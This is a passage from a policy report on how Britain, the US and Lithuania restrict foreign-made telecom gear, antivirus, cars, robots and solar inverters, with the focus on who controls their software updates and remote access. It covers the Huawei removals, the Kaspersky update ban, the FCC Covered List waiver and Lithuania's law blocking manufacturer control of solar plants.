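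The centre therefore found bad engineering but no proof of sabotage. Huawei's defenders can fairly point out that other vendors never faced this much scrutiny and might have done badly too. Bad engineering still makes the compulsion problem worse, because a deliberate security hole looks much like an accidental one. If a dedicated centre could not reliably match one vendor's software to its source code after eight years, a grid regulator would struggle to do so for dozens of inverter brands.

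### Removing the equipment

In January 2020, Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. In July it decided to remove Huawei from 5G altogether, although nobody had found a back door in the meantime. The United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre no longer expected to be able to vouch for those products.

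British telecom companies had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of 2020 and must remove what they have by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the ban and earlier limits would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The government made the 2027 deadline legally binding in 2022. The companies still need Huawei's security patches until they have removed the equipment, so Britain has accepted that a vendor it distrusts will supply updates for more than seven years.

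The United States paid small carriers to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Many were rural companies that had chosen it because it was cheap. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the carriers' approved costs were about $4.98 billion, so the FCC could at first cover only about 40% of them. Many carriers couldn't afford to finish replacing the old equipment and kept it running. Congress provided the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024. The FCC had also put both companies on its Covered List, which it later used against foreign-made robots and inverters.

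European operators expect similar costs from the EU's proposed supplier rules. Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reports that 17 chief executives put the cost at up to €40 billion. They have a reason to estimate high, but the American programme also cost far more than Congress first provided.

### A 90-day licence that lasted 15 months

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to supply it with American technology. The listing did not forbid Huawei to send updates, but Huawei's products contained American components and software, and its phones ran Google's version of Android. Without help from its US suppliers, Huawei could not properly maintain equipment it had already sold, including equipment in rural America.

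Four days later, the department issued a temporary general licence for 90 days. Suppliers could help Huawei keep existing networks running, including with software updates, if the network operator's contract dated from 16 May 2019 or earlier. They could also support phone models already on the market by that date. The licence also covered finding and reporting security flaws. It did not cover new products, so Google could keep sending updates for older Huawei phones but could not supply its apps for new ones.

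The department extended the licence several times and let it expire in August 2020, after almost 15 months. It then made permanent a narrow exception for security research needed to keep existing networks safe and reliable.

The licence was a sensible way to separate old products from new ones, because a contract date is easy to check and customers who had bought Huawei equipment in good faith did not immediately lose security patches. But each extension lasted at most three months, which was too short to replace a phone network and left operators unsure whether support would continue. The licence protected customers from the side effects of a trade restriction, but not from Huawei itself, because it left the company's own access unchanged.

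### Kaspersky's last update

Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to inspect and delete files. It also needs new descriptions of malware, often several times a day. In June 2024, the Commerce Department concluded that Russia could exploit Kaspersky's access and prohibited the company from doing business in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July, and from 29 September it could no longer send customers there updates to its malware descriptions or software.

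Kaspersky said the decision rested on the political climate and theoretical concerns, not on an examination of its products. It had offered to let an independent reviewer check its updates, but the department did not think this would reduce the risk enough. Antivirus updates lose much of their value if they arrive a day late, so a reviewer would have had very little time to check each one.

Customers could legally keep Kaspersky's software, but it would soon have missed new malware. Kaspersky agreed to pass about a million US customers to UltraAV, an antivirus from the American company Pango. In early September, Kaspersky emailed them that UltraAV would take over their protection. From about 19 September, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many Windows computers and installed UltraAV. Customers whose Kaspersky subscription had included a VPN, a program that routes internet traffic through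 another company's servers, also got a VPN. Some customers didn't recognize the new software and suspected malware.

Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection. This is believable, and most customers were probably safer with UltraAV than with an antivirus that no longer received updates. But Kaspersky had also demonstrated the power that worried the government. It replaced its antivirus on a large number of American computers with another program that had the same deep access, and many owners had not knowingly agreed.

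The order gave Kaspersky about 100 days' notice of the update ban, and Kaspersky controlled the update channel throughout that period. A vendor with worse intentions could have used the time to install a hidden trigger. A ban without notice would avoid this risk but leave customers unprotected until they found a replacement.

The ban also worked only because Kaspersky obeyed it. On 30 September, Kaspersky's programs would still have accepted an update signed by the company. The US government could fine the company or prosecute its managers. Those penalties matter to a business that wants to keep trading in the West, but they would hardly deter one acting on its own government's orders in a conflict. Enforcing such a ban technically requires blocking the connection or changing the key that the device trusts.

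Banning updates is also less likely to make people replace hardware than software. Most people will replace antivirus software that no longer gets updates, because it is nearly useless and replacing it takes a few minutes. An inverter keeps producing power and accepting remote commands for years without updates, so its owner has little reason to replace it.

### The US rule on connected cars

The car rule took effect on 17 March 2025. It covers two kinds of technology if a company under Chinese or Russian control designed, developed, made or supplied them. The first is the vehicle connectivity system, the hardware and software that let a car communicate by radio at frequencies above 450 megahertz, such as cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The second is automated driving software that does all the driving in at least some conditions. The rule excludes ordinary driver assistance, laser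 scanners, cameras and satellite navigation receivers.

BIS considered six systems, including driver assistance and battery management, and narrowed the list after companies objected. It kept connectivity because outsiders would have to go through it to reach the car. It kept automated driving because that software has access to almost everything else in the car and because, as with a robot's AI model, nobody can tell from the code how it will behave. BIS gives the example of an update that makes the driving system open a door while the car is moving.

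| Banned from new US cars | Starts with | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 | Firmware, most open-source software, and older code under certain conditions |
| Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year | Repair parts for cars from before model year 2030 |
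| Connected cars sold by a company under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 | None for using software from elsewhere |

A supplier's nationality depends more on who controls it than on where it is located. A German subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, but a German company does not count as Chinese just because it employs Chinese engineers. A large minority shareholding can be enough if it lets a Chinese owner decide important matters.

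The firmware exemption is surprising in a rule about remote access. BIS defines firmware as software written mainly to control a particular piece of hardware, which would include much of the code inside a cellular modem. That code comes with the modem, and the hardware ban will cover Chinese modems from model year 2030. Until then, a carmaker can sell a car with a Chinese modem running Chinese firmware, as long as the software that runs on top of it comes from somewhere else.

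### Old code with a new maintainer

The rule exempts software components that a Chinese or Russian company supplied before 17 March 2026, provided that no such company maintains or alters them after that date. For example, if a Shanghai company wrote a car's Bluetooth software in 2024, the carmaker can use it in a 2027 model if its own engineers take over the source code and fix the bugs. The component loses its exemption if the Shanghai company supplies even one security fix in April 2026.

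The exemption closely follows the compulsion argument. Old code might already contain a back door, but it stays the same while engineers study it, and a new order from Beijing cannot change it. New code from the same company would bring the risk back with every release, so the exemption allows the old software but excludes its supplier.

The cutoff gave carmakers a strong reason to end Chinese maintenance before it took effect, and Venable's *BIS Connected Vehicle Rule Requires Vehicle Software to be Disconnected from China* (2026) warned that it was "fast approaching". AutoConnectedCar's *US Automakers Outing Chinese Code from Connected Cars* (2026) reports that Eagle Wireless, an Ohio company, responded by buying code from Quectel, the Chinese company that leads the world market for cellular modules, and is moving carmakers to modules under American control. These modules cost about 10%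 more.

But the exemption does not require anyone to take over maintenance. A carmaker without the source code, or without engineers who understand it, can comply by leaving the component as it was in March 2026. A car might then carry a known security hole for years because the only company able to fix it is not allowed to.

### What the rule does after the sale

BIS says the rule does not apply to vehicles already on the road, so a Chinese supplier can go on writing software for a 2025 car. One commenter complained that the rule would do nothing about data that cars had already sent to China, and BIS answered that applying it retroactively could not undo that harm. This is true of the data, but a ban on further updates could reduce the risk of someone disabling older cars.

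The rule is less clear about updates to newer cars. It forbids companies to import or sell new cars with prohibited software, but updating a car that someone already owns is neither an import nor a sale. At least 60 days before they first sell each model year, carmakers must declare where their software comes from. They must correct the declaration if they discover a mistake about the source, but a software update alone does not require a new one. A carmaker that added Chinese software by update after the sale would clearly defeat the rule's purpose, but the text covers this less directly than sales.

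The rule also excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Yutong's buses, which Norway tested for remote access, would be exempt on weight alone. BIS promised a separate rule for commercial vehicles.

### Changes in 2026

The Commerce Department made the rule easier to comply with in June 2026 without changing its substance. BIS's *General Authorization No. 1 (Amended)* (2026) lets carmakers import cars with prohibited technology for limited purposes, such as tests that put the car on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year. Companies under Chinese or Russian control normally cannot use this authorization. BIS's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026) lets suppliers apply for approval of their company or a single product, so that carmakers don't each have to investigate the same modem.

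Carmakers can also apply for permission to sell a particular prohibited car. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford did so for the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China and has sold in the United States for years. Owners of earlier Nautiluses can keep driving them even if the department denies the application. The department considers how far the applicant can limit Chinese access, but it does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot learn which safeguards it accepts.

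Congress may soon replace much of this with a stricter law. On 3 December 2026, four members of the House and Senate announced an agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the House could vote in the week of 7 December. The bill adds Iran and North Korea to the countries covered, and bans cars designed or made mainly in any of the four from 1 January 2027. Its hardware ban, which starts in 2030, includes some electronics in electric car batteries. The bill's sponsors talk about protecting American jobs at least as much as about remote access, which makes it harder to tell how much of the ban security alone would justify.

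The bill could also settle whether updates count as transactions. The April version, the US Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), defines a transaction to include "software updates, repairs" and other continuing services for prohibited items. If the final law keeps this wording, it could restrict a Chinese supplier's updates after a car is sold. Lawmakers may have changed the wording since April, and the law might still not cover cars sold before the ban.

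### What happened to products already in use

| Measure | Products already in use | Vendor's updates to them |
|---|---|---|
| British order on Huawei, 2020 | Operators must remove 5G equipment by the end of 2027 | Continue until removal |
| US replacement programme | Small carriers remove equipment with federal money | Can continue until removal |
| US licence for Huawei's suppliers, 2019–20 | Stay in use | Continue, with help from US suppliers |
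| Kaspersky order, 2024 | Customers may keep them | Banned after about 100 days |
| US car rule, 2025 | Stay on the road | Continue for cars sold before the ban |

How quickly each measure took effect depended more on how hard the product was to replace than on how dangerous the government thought it was. Kaspersky's customers could switch to another antivirus program in minutes, so the government could cut off updates within months. Replacing equipment in phone networks took years and billions of dollars. The government did not try to do the same for cars, although cars, unlike antivirus programs, can kill people.

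Solar inverters are more like cars than phone networks, because each belongs to a different household and replacing one takes an electrician. If governments follow the car rule and ban only new sales, existing inverters will disappear only as they wear out, commonly after 10 to 15 years. In Europe, Huawei and Sungrow could each already switch off more than 10 gigawatts on a sunny day, and a ban on new sales would leave most of that power under their control well into the 2030s.

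The car rule's exemption for old code suggests a faster approach of keeping the device and changing who maintains it. The new maintainer of a rooftop inverter would need a signing key as well as the source code. The old vendor would have to hand over its key or send a final update that installs a new one.

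## How do US restrictions on foreign-made robots and inverters treat updates?

A temporary US waiver lets manufacturers keep updating the software on foreign-made robots and inverters authorized before 28 July 2026, until at least the start of 2029. The US government stopped authorizing new foreign-made models on that day, and without the waiver, an earlier rule would automatically have barred security patches for the old ones too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does not check what the updates do, so manufacturers have as much access to devices already in use as before.

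### How a radio rule came to block security patches

A new model needs FCC authorization, which is normally a routine check against radio interference. The Covered List makes it a security measure, because equipment on the list cannot get authorization.

The list began in March 2021 with five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Since December 2025 the government has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them. It started with drones, then added home routers in March 2026 and inverters and mobile robots on 28 July. A group of security agencies convened by the White House, not the FCC, assessed the risks. The group sent the FCC a determination for each type of product, and the FCC (2026) concluded that the law then required it to list them.

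An authorization covers a device as the manufacturer described it to the FCC. A manufacturer that changes the device later can often keep the authorization by making a "permissive change", of which there are three classes:

- Class I changes do not worsen the radio characteristics the manufacturer reported, and generally need no filing.
- Class II changes worsen them but keep them within the legal limits. The manufacturer has to submit test results and wait for an acknowledgement before it markets the modified device.
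- Class III changes use software to alter a radio's frequency, power or type of modulation. The FCC proposed this class in the Federal Register (2001).

In October 2025 the FCC stopped allowing all three classes of permissive change for listed equipment, effective December. This makes some sense when the government distrusts a particular company, because the company could otherwise turn an old authorized model into a new one through a series of small changes. But the rule had a much wider effect once the government started listing whole categories of equipment. A robot authorized in 2024 became listed equipment in July 2026, and the rule then barred its manufacturer from sending it even a security patch.

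The FCC had already faced this problem with drones. It listed them on 22 December 2025 and did not waive the ban on updates until 21 January, so for about a month the rules forbade patches for drones already in use. In its January notice, the FCC argued that the safety and security features of drones "uniquely support a limited waiver". By July it had exempted routers, inverters and robots for much the same reasons.

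### What the waiver allows

The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), released on the day of the July listing, allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that ensure "the continued functionality of the devices", such as security patches and changes that keep a device compatible with different operating systems. The waiver applies only to models authorized before 28 July. It covers Class I and Class II changes but excludes hardware, and it lasts until at least 1 January 2029.

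A household that buys an inverter in January 2027 can count on only two years of updates, though inverters commonly last 10 to 15 years. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the drone and router waivers to the same date. In it, the office promised to recommend a permanent rule "as soon as practicable". *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, still described the permanent rules as pending on 27 October.

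The FCC seems likely to extend the waiver again, since it would find it hard to defend cutting off patches to so many devices. If the waiver lapsed, the devices would still work and accept remote commands, but any security holes they had by then would remain.

### Does a new skill count as a permitted update?

Suppose a foreign-made robot authorized in 2025 gets a new AI model in 2027 that lets it climb stairs. The new model doesn't affect the robot's radio, so it is unclear whether the radio rules apply.

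The text of the rules in the eCFR offers some support for the view that the restrictions don't cover certain software updates. Software changes that "do not affect the radio frequency emissions" need no filing, and companies other than the holder of the authorization may make them. This provision comes before the paragraph that stops allowing permissive changes to listed equipment. A manufacturer could therefore argue that installing a new AI model for walking isn't a permissive change, so the ban doesn't apply and no waiver is needed.

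The FCC evidently disagrees. In 2001 it proposed putting such software changes in Class I, and in its July notice it said that without the waiver the ban would cover security patches, most of which don't affect the radio either. The law firm Stoel Rives argues in *It Happened* that the need for a waiver confirms that the ban reaches software on devices already in the field. A manufacturer would be unwise to risk its US business on the opposite reading.

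If the ban applies, the new model has to fit the waiver. Climbing stairs for the first time is not "continued functionality" in the ordinary sense. But the same training may also have made the robot fall less often, so the manufacturer could truthfully describe the update as a safety improvement. It cannot separate the two effects, because all of the model's skills share the same weights. A Class I change needs no filing, so the manufacturer alone decides whether the update fits the waiver, and the FCC would have to investigate to check. In practice, the waiver probably allows almost any software update that leaves the radio unchanged.

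Replacing a robot's AI model probably needs no permission if the model runs in a data centre. The government's definition of a robot includes remote software and model weights, but the rules on permissive changes concern the authorized device, and replacing a remote model changes nothing inside the robot.

| Change to a foreign-made robot authorized before 28 July 2026 | Treatment until at least 1 January 2029 |
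|---|---|
| Security patch | Allowed under the waiver |
| Software fix that worsens radio performance within legal limits | Allowed once the FCC has acknowledged the test results |
| Software that gives the radio a new frequency or more power | Barred, because the waiver leaves out Class III |
| New AI model on the robot that adds a skill | Unclear, and the manufacturer decides in practice |
| New AI model in a data centre | Probably outside the rules |
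| Redesigned hardware | Barred unless the FCC grants an individual waiver |
| Remote command, such as "stop" | Outside the rules |

### Which devices count as robots and inverters

Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, another law firm's guide, sets out the July definitions. An "advanced robotic device" moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a person and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms). It senses its surroundings, has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and runs software that controls functions such as navigation, data collection or remote operation. The weight includes any docking station, so the definition covers some light household robots. It excludes stationary industrial arms, connected cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles and medical devices.

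The July definition of an inverter included almost any device that converts between direct and alternating current and has a Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or similar connection. On 20 August the FCC (2026) narrowed the definition to "utility-interactive" inverters, meaning those designed to work in parallel with the grid and sometimes supply power to it. It took this wording from the product standard UL 1741. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) reasoned that an inverter that cannot connect to the grid can cause only local problems. This is sensible, because switching off an inverter in a remote cabin doesn't affect the grid's frequency.

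*FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) described the August change as a reversal, but the change also closed a possible gap. Stoel Rives had pointed out that the July definition named only wireless connections, while inverters at large solar plants often use wired ones. The August definition includes Ethernet and other wired links. It also includes inverters that merely have a place for a communication module, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by selling the module separately.

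### What counts as foreign-made

The test for both categories comes from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. The device must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% for devices delivered from 2029.

Suppose a company assembles a robot in Texas from $10,000 worth of parts. If $6,000 worth are American, the robot counts as foreign-produced. If $7,000 worth are American, it counts as domestic, but only until the end of 2028. Parts from allied countries count as foreign, so buying motors from Japan instead of China does not help the robot qualify as domestic.

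Lawyers disagree about whether a robot assembled in the United States entirely from Chinese parts could count as American. The Buy American rules for government purchases drop the component test for products that are commercially available off the shelf, and such a robot could qualify if that exception also applied here. Stoel Rives notes that the July documents do not address the point. Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the restrictions, argues that the exception concerns only purchases, while the Covered List governs sales and imports. For inverters, the August definition repeats the percentages in full, which favours Alden's reading.

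Inverters can also qualify as domestic if they are eligible for a federal tax credit for US manufacturing, which excludes products made with material assistance from certain foreign entities. The Department of War argued that Congress had already decided to treat such inverters as domestic production.

None of these tests depends on who writes or signs the software. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the robot definition mentions AI model weights, but coverage depends entirely on the hardware's origin. A Chinese-owned company could build an inverter in Ohio with enough American parts, get it authorized and keep the signing key in Shenzhen, unless another rule stopped it. An American company that assembled the same inverter in Mexico would need special approval, even if all its programmers and servers were in Ohio. The US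 rule on connected cars comes much closer to addressing who controls updates, because it depends on which country controls the supplier.

Under a newer FCC rule, in effect since 13 October 2026, a device can also lose market access if it contains certain "logic-bearing" components, such as processors, from a company named on the Covered List. *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC has already barred two products because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The rule could reduce the risk of hidden functions in the hardware, but it does not restrict who may update the finished device.

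### Intel's transport vehicles

Hardware changes to older models need an individual waiver, and Intel got the first one for robots. Intel uses foreign-made automated vehicles to move materials around its US factories, and has used some of them for more than 20 years. It told the FCC on 16 October that it had found no proven American alternative and that replacing the vehicles would take years. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026), Intel applied as a precaution because it was not sure the vehicles counted as advanced robotic devices.

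The FCC agreed six days later, citing possible disruption to Intel's customers. Its order lets Intel use, maintain and modify the listed vehicles for one year. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reported that Intel was worried its machines would not receive updates. The July waiver already allowed many software updates, as the order notes, so the new permission matters mainly for hardware.

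The FCC had granted similar relief for routers. In May it partly approved a petition from AT&T, whose suppliers needed to make two types of hardware change (FCC, *AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers* describes another one-year waiver, for members of two associations of internet providers. Each decision was reasonable, but they favour organizations with lawyers and an important service to protect. A small warehouse with ten foreign robots is less likely to know that it needs a waiver, and the robots' manufacturer may not think ten customers are worth a petition.

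The hardware rule may gradually remove older models from the market even though the FCC still allows their sale. Component makers regularly discontinue chips, and a robot maker normally redesigns the circuit board to use a replacement. If that redesign counts as a hardware change, the robot maker needs a waiver to keep selling the model.

### What Conditional Approval asks for

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new foreign-made model can apply for Conditional Approval, which takes the model off the Covered List. The Department of War decides on robots, and either that department or the Department of Homeland Security decides on inverters. Companies must apply by 1 January 2028, but the departments have no deadline to respond, and the guidance describes no appeal process.

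Squire Patton Boggs summarizes the information a company must provide:

- **Ownership:** everyone who holds 5% or more, the nationality of directors and senior executives, and any influence or funding from a foreign government.
- **Supply chain:** the country of origin of every component, the design, the software and the firmware, as well as which entities are responsible for software updates.
- **US manufacturing:** a plan with dates, investment, expected hiring and factory space, and a named person or office that reports on progress every quarter.

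Stoel Rives describes the guidance as a test of onshoring (moving production to the United States) rather than a security audit. The guidance does not require an examination of the code or an independent statement about the firmware. A manufacturer also cannot qualify by showing that nobody can manipulate the device remotely.

Suppose a German company makes an inverter that rejects any firmware its owner has not approved, but the company has no plans for an American factory. A competitor can update all its inverters without their owners' approval and promises to build a plant in Georgia. Under the published criteria, the competitor is more likely to be approved, even though its inverters are easier to misuse.

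The government justified the restrictions by citing dependence on foreign supply and the risk of cyberattack. A new US factory helps reduce that dependence, but it does much less to prevent cyberattacks, because a company can build devices in Georgia and still send their updates from another country.

The question about software updates has some value because the departments have complete discretion and could reject a company whose updates come from a supplier they distrust. An approved company must also disclose material changes, which would presumably include handing its update service to someone else. But the questions, as Squire Patton Boggs summarizes them, do not cover who holds the signing keys, whether a second party must approve an update, or who can shut the devices down.

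Once the government has approved a model, the ordinary rules on permissive changes should apply to it, so its updates need no waiver. But the approval can end if the company knowingly breaks its terms or misleads the government. The model would then be listed equipment again, and the July waiver would not help because it covers only models authorized before 28 July 2026. On a literal reading, if a manufacturer knowingly broke its commitments on US production, for example, customers who bought the device in good faith would lose their security patches. The FCC could prevent this by extending the waiver to every device authorized before it was listed.

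Squire Patton Boggs notes that the government granted some earlier approvals fairly quickly, such as those for home routers. As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have announced one for a robot or an inverter.

### The case for acting early

Alden argues that a country should restrict foreign robots before it depends on them. A robot can film a factory or home, receive commands and updates, and move around, so a hostile manufacturer could steal data, withhold updates, disable the robot or use it in an attack. Requiring companies to store their data in the United States would address only the data theft. Alden expects acting now to cost far less than replacing millions of robots later.

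The argument for restricting equipment before it is widely used is that replacing it later can be expensive. The approved costs of replacing small American carriers' Huawei and ZTE equipment were almost $5 billion. Few homes have a humanoid robot yet, so a restriction now disrupts few people. The argument is weaker for inverters, because Chinese-headquartered companies already had nearly half of the US market.

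Supporters also want to create a market for American robots. According to Alden, US researchers and start-ups overwhelmingly use robots from the Chinese company Unitree, and no American firm can sensibly invest in a cheap, open alternative while competing with subsidized Chinese production. Alden dismisses fears that the restrictions will hold back research, since a company or laboratory can still import up to 4,000 units of a new model for testing and development. The FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40, and Alden supports the cut.

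The July listing does not stop sales of Unitree's G1, the humanoid that Alden calls the dominant research platform, because the FCC had already authorized it. Since robots improve largely through software, a G1 bought in 2028 could run a much better AI model than one bought in 2026 if the FCC interprets its waiver broadly. New American robots would then have to compete with it. A strict interpretation would better protect American manufacturers but deny improvements to people who already own a G1.

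### Objections to the restrictions

Critics reasonably call the process erratic. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, counted the May extension as the third time the FCC had to retreat from the practical consequences of its listings. The government amended the drone entry four times in seven months and changed the definition of an inverter after 23 days. Correcting mistakes quickly is better than leaving them in place, and the FCC did at least issue the update waiver for inverters and robots on the first day. But designing a product takes longer than the time between these changes, and manufacturers cannot tell which parts of the rule will survive.

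The restrictions apply to robots and inverters from every foreign country, but the evidence behind them is mostly about China. Squire Patton Boggs thinks it is fair to question whether the record justifies treating all foreign production alike, though it doubts that a court challenge would succeed. It cites a Reuters report that the government is expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, as it did with drones and routers. If the government does, the rule will in practice discriminate by nationality, through exemption decisions that are harder to examine than a published list of countries.

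China's embassy in Washington had already complained in 2025 that the report of undocumented radios was a smear. A rule that names no country gives Beijing less obvious grounds to complain of discrimination, but it would have stronger grounds if a series of exemptions covered everyone else.

The SunSpec Alliance complains that the government has confused cybersecurity with trade policy. It is largely right about the method, because a manufacturer can meet the domestic-content test while shipping products with unsigned firmware and a default password.

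The restrictions' most serious weakness is that they leave devices already in use connected to their manufacturers. According to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026), owners can keep their devices and shops can go on selling models authorized earlier. In its case against foreign inverters, the government cites a manufacturer that remotely disabled inverters after a commercial dispute, apparently Deye in 2024. Deye had already sold those inverters, so refusing to authorize its next model would not have kept them running. The July waiver also lets manufacturers go on sending new firmware to devices like them.

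## Can a country keep the equipment and cut off the manufacturer's access?

A country can keep foreign inverters and block their manufacturer from controlling them remotely, at least at plants large enough to justify a gateway and someone to run it. Lithuania now requires solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts to block this control, and its grid operators can disconnect plants that don't comply. The law doesn't cover most rooftop systems, and the manufacturer still writes the firmware. The EU has started by refusing to fund new projects that use inverters from high-risk countries, but this doesn't affect plants already running.

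### What Lithuania's law requires

Lithuania dropped the idea of a full ban on Chinese equipment in solar and wind parks, according to pv Europe, which cites low prices as a main reason the equipment is so common there. Instead, parliament voted on 12 November 2024 to restrict remote access, by 79 votes to 1 with six abstentions. Owners can keep their Chinese equipment but have to add safeguards. LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024) reports that the country then had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above 100 kilowatts, some with Chinese control systems.

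Article 73-3 of Lithuania's electricity law contains the rule, which applies to entities from countries that the national security strategy lists as threats, including China. ESMC, the lobby group of European solar manufacturers, summarizes it as a ban on access that would let such an entity remotely change a plant's power settings or turn the plant on or off. New plants have had to comply since 1 May 2025, and grid operators must not connect any that don't. Owners of existing plants had until 1 May 2026 to comply.

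This wording covers control, so a manufacturer can apparently still receive data from the plant. It is less clear about firmware, but pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* describes the law as barring remote updates, maintenance and configuration by the manufacturer without a third party. Moving the manufacturer's servers to Vilnius would not avoid the restriction, because the law limits who has access, wherever the servers are.

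Business groups objected to the draft. LVK (2024), the Lithuanian business confederation, argued that companies with large solar plants had already protected themselves because they would be the first to suffer from a break-in. It also pointed out that new EU cybersecurity rules would cover many of the same companies, including food producers with solar plants. The complaint about overlapping rules is fair. The argument that companies already protect themselves is weaker, because a company has little reason to pay to prevent the damage others would suffer if hundreds of plants stopped together. Protection against hackers also doesn't stop a manufacturer to which the company has given a login.

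### Audits, instructions and disconnection

A grid operator can easily refuse to connect a new plant. For plants already running, Lithuania at first relied on its energy regulator, VERT. An official who found a breach could give the owner a binding instruction to correct it and could ask the grid operator for a technical assessment first.

The enforcement procedure began with the plant's permit. In the Lithuanian government's *Aiškinamasis raštas* ("Explanatory note"), the energy ministry concedes that some plants above 100 kilowatts don't need one, because households and businesses that generate power for their own use are exempt. A factory with 500 kilowatts of solar panels on its roof could therefore be subject to the access rule while the regulator lacked a clear procedure for enforcing it.

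To close this gap, the ministry proposed a draft amendment, the Lithuanian government's *Lietuvos Respublikos elektros energetikos įstatymo Nr. VIII-1881* (2026). The grid operator would look for shortcomings and report them to the owner and the regulator, and the regulator would then issue the instruction. The ministry planned for this to start on 1 July 2026.

By early June 2026, Lithuania's grid operators could also disconnect solar plants that did not meet the cybersecurity requirements, as *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026) reported. The regulator's decision to require audits of plants above 100 kilowatts took effect in the spring, according to kl.lt's *Kaip vyksta saulės elektrinių auditai?* ("How do audits of solar plants work?").

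Lithuania does not seem to have published how many plants met the May deadline or what their owners spent. IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, reports only that operators are following government recommendations and looking for technical ways to depend less on outside control systems.

As a rough estimate, suppose the equipment, installation and first audit cost €5,000 per plant, whatever its size, or €5 million for a thousand plants. That is €50 per kilowatt for a 100-kilowatt plant and €1 per kilowatt for a 5-megawatt one. A 500-kilowatt plant might produce 65 megawatt-hours in June, worth €3,250 at €50 per megawatt-hour. Its owner would lose about €6,500 from two summer months off the grid, more than the cost of complying.

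### Separating a plant from its manufacturer

A warehouse might have five 100-kilowatt inverters from a Chinese manufacturer. Each inverter reports to a data logger, a small box that connects to the manufacturer's cloud service. An ordinary firewall blocks connections from outside, but the logger opens the connection from inside, and the manufacturer sends commands back over it.

The owner first needs a list of every data connection into the plant. Besides the logger's cable, there may be a SIM card for support, Wi-Fi in each inverter and a Bluetooth link for the installer's phone. A technician then removes the SIM card, turns off the radios and changes the passwords. If an inverter contains a cellular radio that the documents don't mention, like those Reuters reported in 2025, the technician will miss it unless someone opens the case or scans for transmissions.

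A local controller, an industrial computer wired to all five inverters, then takes over the cloud's everyday work. It reads the inverters' output and sets how much power they supply. Italy is requiring central controllers at solar and wind plants above 100 kilowatts, with deadlines up to 2028, according to pv magazine's *Italian solar sector gears up for cybersecurity regulations on PV systems* (2026). The rule is about adjusting plants' output remotely and does not ban access by manufacturers, but it will put much of the necessary hardware in place.

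The next safeguard is a gateway between the controller and the internet. It should block everything except a short list of permitted connections, such as those to the grid operator and the company that maintains the plant. Blocking only the manufacturer's known addresses would be much weaker. Some German owners of Deye microinverters tried that, but their devices still received new firmware.

The maintenance company acts as a domestic intermediary that holds the passwords, watches for faults and sends any commands. If the manufacturer needs data to diagnose a problem, the intermediary can send a copy of the error log. It could also install a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so that the manufacturer sees the plant's readings continuously but cannot send anything back.

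When the manufacturer releases new firmware, the intermediary downloads the file and verifies its signature. It can compare the file's hash with the one customers in other countries received, which would expose a special version for Lithuania. It then installs the firmware on a test inverter, simulates dips in voltage and frequency, and sets the clock a year ahead to see whether the inverter stops on a later date. If nothing goes wrong, the intermediary updates a few plants first and the rest over several days.

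These tests would catch a faulty voltage setting and probably a simple shutdown date. They could easily miss a trigger that depends on an unusual combination of conditions, because the intermediary normally cannot read the source code. An inverter can measure its own output and the grid's frequency, so hidden firmware could still activate when it is sunny and the grid is unstable, without any outside signal.

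Separation still removes much of the manufacturer's power. A foreign government could decide during a crisis to have inverters shut down over a live connection. Without that connection, the manufacturer would have to hide the instruction months or years earlier, get it past the intermediary and accept that it could not call off the shutdown. Most foreign governments would probably find that much less useful.

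Offline inverters reportedly kept working during Deye's 2024 lock, which is some evidence that disconnected devices are safer. But a manufacturer could program an inverter to stop if it can't reach the server for 30 days. A buyer can check for this by running one inverter offline for a few months before ordering the rest.

The intermediary is also a new target. If it maintains 300 plants, an intruder who steals its passwords can control all of them. In the Polish attack of December 2025, intruders got into at least 30 wind and solar farms through flaws in the systems used for secure remote access. Lithuania would gain little if a few small maintenance companies ended up with the manufacturer's old access and weaker security.

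### What the owner gives up

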